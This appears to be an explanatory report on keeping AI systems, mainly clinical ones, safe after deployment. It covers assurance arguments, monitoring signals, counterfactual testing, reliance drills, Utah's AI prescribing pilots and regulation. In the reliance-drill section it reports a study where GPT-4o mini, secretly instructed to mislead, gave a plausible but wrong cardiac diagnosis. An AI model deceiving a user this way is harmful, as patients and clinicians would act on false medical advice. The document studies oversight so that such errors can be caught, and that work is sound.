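Suppose a hospital wants to justify using a sepsis alert. It claims that many patients with sepsis get antibiotics sooner because of the alert. The context for this claim is the hospital's adult wards, version 2.1 of the software, a fixed threshold, and alerts sent to the bedside nurse's phone.

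| Sub-claim | Evidence | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results reach the software within ten minutes | Three months of system logs | Well, until someone changes the record system |
| The software flags 60% of patients with sepsis before a doctor suspects it | A silent trial on the same wards | Well, for this version and threshold |
| Nurses examine 90% of flagged patients within half an hour | Attendance records from a training course | Not at all: this is an untested assumption about people |
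| Doctors promptly treat 80% of the patients with sepsis whom nurses report to them | A reader study at another hospital | Partly, because those doctors had no ward to run |

If all four sub-claims hold, the alert speeds up treatment for 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 43% of patients with sepsis. If nurses tire of false alarms and examine only half of the flagged patients in time, the figure is 24%. The hospital can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, because it records who attended the course but not what nurses do during night shifts. Writing the argument down at least lets the hospital see that watching nurses respond for two weeks would be more useful than another silent trial, and that a lower threshold would undermine the third sub-claim as well as the second, since nurses would get more alerts.

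People who write assurance arguments usually want the system to pass. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, a British inquiry found that the team behind its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assurance argument is therefore more convincing if someone with no stake in the outcome has tried to find flaws in it.

AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of the argument about a machine-learning model. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the argument. In the last stage, developers test the model inside the larger system and log its erroneous behaviour. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements assigned to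 the model in a separate analysis of the whole system. If the people doing that analysis assume that nurses will respond to 90% of alerts, developers can follow all six stages without testing that assumption.

### Four signals and what they miss

Hospitals can watch for changes using four kinds of routine data.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | The same day | Faulty equipment, a new mix of patients | Whether the model makes more mistakes |
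| Delayed outcomes | Weeks or months later | Actual mistakes | Recent mistakes, and patients nobody followed up |
| Override rates | The same day | A change in how staff respond | Whether staff or the system were right |
| Incident reports | Days or months later | Harms that nobody thought to measure | Mistakes that nobody noticed |

Input statistics are easy to collect, but the size of a change in the data does not reliably indicate how much harm it will do. Outcomes measure performance more directly but take longer to arrive. If patients wait three months for an echocardiogram and the heart-sound program assesses 200 patients a week, it will assess about 2,600 more patients before the hospital learns how it did on the first. The tool's alerts can also change the outcomes, so a warning that saved a patient can look like a false alarm.

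Even a change in the override rate can have more than one explanation. Suppose staff used to overrule 100 of every 1,000 outputs, and all 100 were wrong. If staff now overrule 50, the vendor may have halved the number of mistakes, or the system may still make 100 and staff may now miss half of them. To find out, a hospital could ask a second doctor to judge a random sample of cases, including ones where staff accepted the output, without seeing the output or the first decision.

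Incident reports depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, only 6 of 48 participants later mentioned that the system had got worse, although its advice had become entirely wrong.

### Counts without conditions

Regulators also collect incident reports, but these may not show which system is safest. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that records gathered for compliance can support a claim about performance only if the claim includes the conditions of use. Their examples come from self-driving cars. California has published how often companies' test cars "disengaged", meaning that automated driving stopped and a person took over. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city centre, even if their software is identical.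 NHTSA's national crash reports have other problems. Companies differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes, several reports can describe the same crash, and the counts don't come with the number of miles driven.

The same problems can reverse a comparison between two hospitals that use the same alert.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 4 |
| Alerts | 40,000 | 5,000 |
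| Reported incidents per 1,000 alerts | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of incidents that staff report | 60% | 20% |
| Actual incidents per 1,000 alerts | 0.5 | 4 |

Hospital A reports three times as many incidents as Hospital B, but its alerts are only an eighth as likely to lead to one. Hospital B may also have sicker patients, and neither rate shows how patients would fare without the alert.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which evaluators would write before they interpret the data. The contract defines the outcome, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how events get into the records, and what the system is compared with. In an assurance argument, most of this belongs in the stated context. The paper is a position piece with no new data, so it doesn't show that such contracts lead to better decisions.

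Keeping assurance valid after release also requires someone to supply the data. Researchers studying Waymo's driverless cars could compare crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers because they had the company's mileage data. The organisation with the best data is often the one with the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude such companies, but want them to disclose their methods and let others repeat the analysis where possible.

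### Rerunning old cases under new conditions

While a hospital waits for outcomes, it can estimate a model's current accuracy by making old cases resemble new ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that separates changes in the population from faults in how computers record it.

The distinction matters because both can look the same in the data. In their main example, a music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people have lost interest, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a broken link between databases fills in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. A standard method, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, assumes that the people have changed. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate the model's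 F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was off by 0.01 when listening really fell, but by 0.16 when the link broke, which was worse than assuming that nothing had changed (0.09).

Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients will deteriorate. Since its release, the share of patients over 65 has risen from 20% to 50%. A fault has also deleted the ages from a random 60% of records, and the software fills in the average age. The hospital has old cases with known outcomes, and proceeds as follows:

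1. It checks its system logs to find out which data the fault affects.
2. It deletes the age from a random 60% of the old cases and fills in the average, as the live software does.
3. It uses the new records that still have an age to find today's mix of patients, and weights the old cases to match.
4. It runs the model on the altered cases and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.

| What the hospital reproduces | Error, 65 and under | Error, over 65 | Overall error |
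|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 15% | 7.0% |
| The older patients | 5% | 15% | 10.0% |
| The missing ages | 8% | 25% | 11.4% |
| Both | 8% | 25% | 16.5% |

The model's current error is therefore about 16.5%, and repairing the fault would lower it by 6.5 percentage points. Using the old mix of patients, the hospital would have estimated the benefit at 4.4 points.

Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to real datasets. In the streaming case with missing data, estimating the model's accuracy as if nothing had changed gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Reweighting alone reduced the error to 4.9 points, and reproducing both kinds of change reduced it to 3.0.

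The researchers also followed the streaming model for 12 simulated weeks in which outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a broken link affected many records, but repairing it would have helped the model very little, so fixing the biggest visible change first would have been a bad choice. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. It assumes that people with the same true characteristics still behave as they used to, so it can't detect a change in that behaviour, known as a concept shift.

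In most of the experiments, the researchers also told the method which faults they had added, whereas a hospital would have to find them. The method tests only the model, so for the sepsis alert it could update the 60% in the second sub-claim but not the 90% in the third.

### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can test whether people still catch a system's mistakes by planting some deliberately. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

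Hunter and colleagues describe five steps. The organisation chooses an error that matters but isn't obvious, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm and then helps people who missed the error. The error can come from the AI. In one example, they gave GPT-4o mini an exam question about an unusual heart sound and secretly instructed it to mislead the user. It named a narrowed aortic valve, with a plausible explanation, although the right answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

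In the medical scenario, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted error. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the email system blocks it. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day meets a planted error about once every 20 working days, and needs about 400 working days to meet 20 of them. If she catches 16, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Forty such doctors would together meet about 40 planted errors in 20 working days. A hospital can learn fairly quickly whether its doctors as a group catch mistakes, but it would need years to judge any one of them accurately.

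Planting more errors would speed this up but could change what the drill measures. If real mistakes occur in one draft in 200 and the hospital plants one in every 20, doctors will see 11 times as many errors as usual. They will probably read more carefully, so the drill will overestimate the share of mistakes they normally catch. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the system's own.

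A person can miss an AI's error without relying on the AI too much. Hunter and colleagues call a person over-reliant only if she follows advice on a problem she would solve better alone. Suppose half of the doctors in a test accept an error planted in a diagnosis. If 70% of similar doctors get the case right without AI, reliance accounts for roughly 20 points of the 50% failure rate, and the difficulty of the case accounts for the other 30. The cause of the failure affects the remedy but not the assurance argument, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way.

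Drills raise ethical concerns because they deceive the people they test and could harm patients if the block on a faulty message fails. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may also become anxious, start to reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They suggest debriefing people after each drill, avoiding drills during emergencies and letting doctors suspend them. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment. Organisations could also ask staff to consent in advance to unannounced drills, and could report results for groups instead of individuals.

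Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, some of whom would go through one or two drills during an hour of exam questions, but they give no results. Until someone runs such a trial, drills are more promising for measuring reliance than for improving it.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system treats only adults without severe acne and uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved topical treatments.

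Oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would show that it is below about 0.6%. (If the 500 patients include the first 100, the second stage adds only 400, and a clean run there gives 0.75%.) But the reviewers can count only the errors they notice. If they catch a share *s* of the errors, a clean run of *n* prescriptions gives a limit of about

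$$\frac{3}{n\,s}.$$

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Limit after 100 clean prescriptions | Limit after 500 clean prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% |

The last row is plausible, since inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the correct rating in only about 20% of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Acne may be easier to judge than a mammogram, but a reliance drill could replace the guess with a measurement. A drill would be fairly safe in the first stage because the prescriptions wait for approval.

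A clean run is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. Many disagreements may be harmless, because acne often has more than one reasonable treatment. The state therefore needs a definition of an error that doesn't depend on whether the reviewer would have chosen the same treatment, and a rule for how many errors are too many. If reviewers who catch everything find two errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6%, compared with 3% if they find none.

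The first stage tests the AI together with a supervising physician, which is a different system from the one used in the last stage. Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 4% of prescriptions and the physician catches three-quarters of them. Then 1% of patients receive a wrong prescription in the first stage, compared with nearly 4% in the last. Good results among the first 100 patients would therefore be a poor guide to later results. The first stage can still provide evidence about the AI alone if the company records what the AI proposed before the physician corrected it.

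A weekly sample gives much weaker protection. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 50, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would appear in the sample about once every 20 weeks. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be harder to defend for a drug that can do serious harm.

Utah already had a higher-stakes pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines. According to Healthesystems, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by monthly reviews. In early data reported by TechTarget, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician.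 Clinicians who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with most of them.

Utah's medical licensing board had called for the renewal pilot's suspension in April (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*). Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes one concern, that some patients need frequent dose changes or have conditions that change quickly. A physician who sees only the same record as the AI may agree with a renewal because the record doesn't show that the patient's health has changed.

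The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports that include how often physicians agreed with the system. The company must also report harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bad reaction and goes to another clinic may never appear in the records. The state could look for such cases by following up a random sample of patients, as researchers did by telephone in the Kenyan trial.

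Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share data with outside auditors the state has vetted. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm the system's output causes, and specifies that the state does not endorse the technology. The contract waives only some state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises federal questions, including whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review.

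### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act of 2024 ties a system's assessment to its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Article 9 also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If these rules applied to driver assistance, a maker in Tesla's position could not deal with an obvious misuse just by leaving it out of the intended purpose.

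Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. These duties make oversight possible, but the Act does not explicitly require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes. Article 9 arguably implies this requirement, because providers must judge the remaining risk acceptable, which is hard to do without knowing whether their safeguards work.

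The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As the Detroit arrests show, the second check adds little if both people compare the same poor photograph with the same similar-looking face.

Once a high-risk system is released, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

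Under a 2022 US law, a medical device manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA, describing future changes, how the company will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This helps keep the evidence up to date as the device changes, but the result depends on what the company tests. For example, the heart-sound program update described earlier would pass a plan that tested only the program, because it made the program 5 points more accurate, even though the doctor using it became 6 points less accurate.

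Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which can also order follow-up studies of some devices. Manufacturers have no general duty to measure an AI device's accuracy in routine use. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure it.

The FDA does ask for some evidence about users. Where a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm, it recommends testing the device in realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each group of users. Such a test can reveal a confusing alert. But if 15 people all succeed, that shows only that the failure rate is below about 18%, and the test doesn't have to include cases where the AI gives wrong advice. US law also exempts some advisory software from device rules if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Manufacturers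 don't have to show that professionals actually do this review.

Of the three sets of rules, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals most directly with how people and AI work together. It calls testing in areas such as human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" (trust that matches how reliable the system is) critical to avoiding costly rework. It also warns that the usual comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent changes make it hard to generalise from any one test. But the guidebook only advises government test teams and sets no binding requirements, and its first edition leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to later editions.

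| | Binding? | What it asks about people | Must anyone show that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from the postponed dates | Overseers can understand, overrule and stop the system | Not explicitly |
| FDA rules and guidance | Partly; the user tests are a recommendation | Users can carry out critical tasks safely | In part, for devices where mistakes could do serious harm |
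| US defence guidebook | No | Testers examine trust and teamwork | No, but it recommends relevant tests |

None of the three contains a general duty to measure, after release, how many of a system's mistakes people catch. A regulator could add one by requiring each monitoring report to also state how many errors the organisation planted and how many of those its staff caught.
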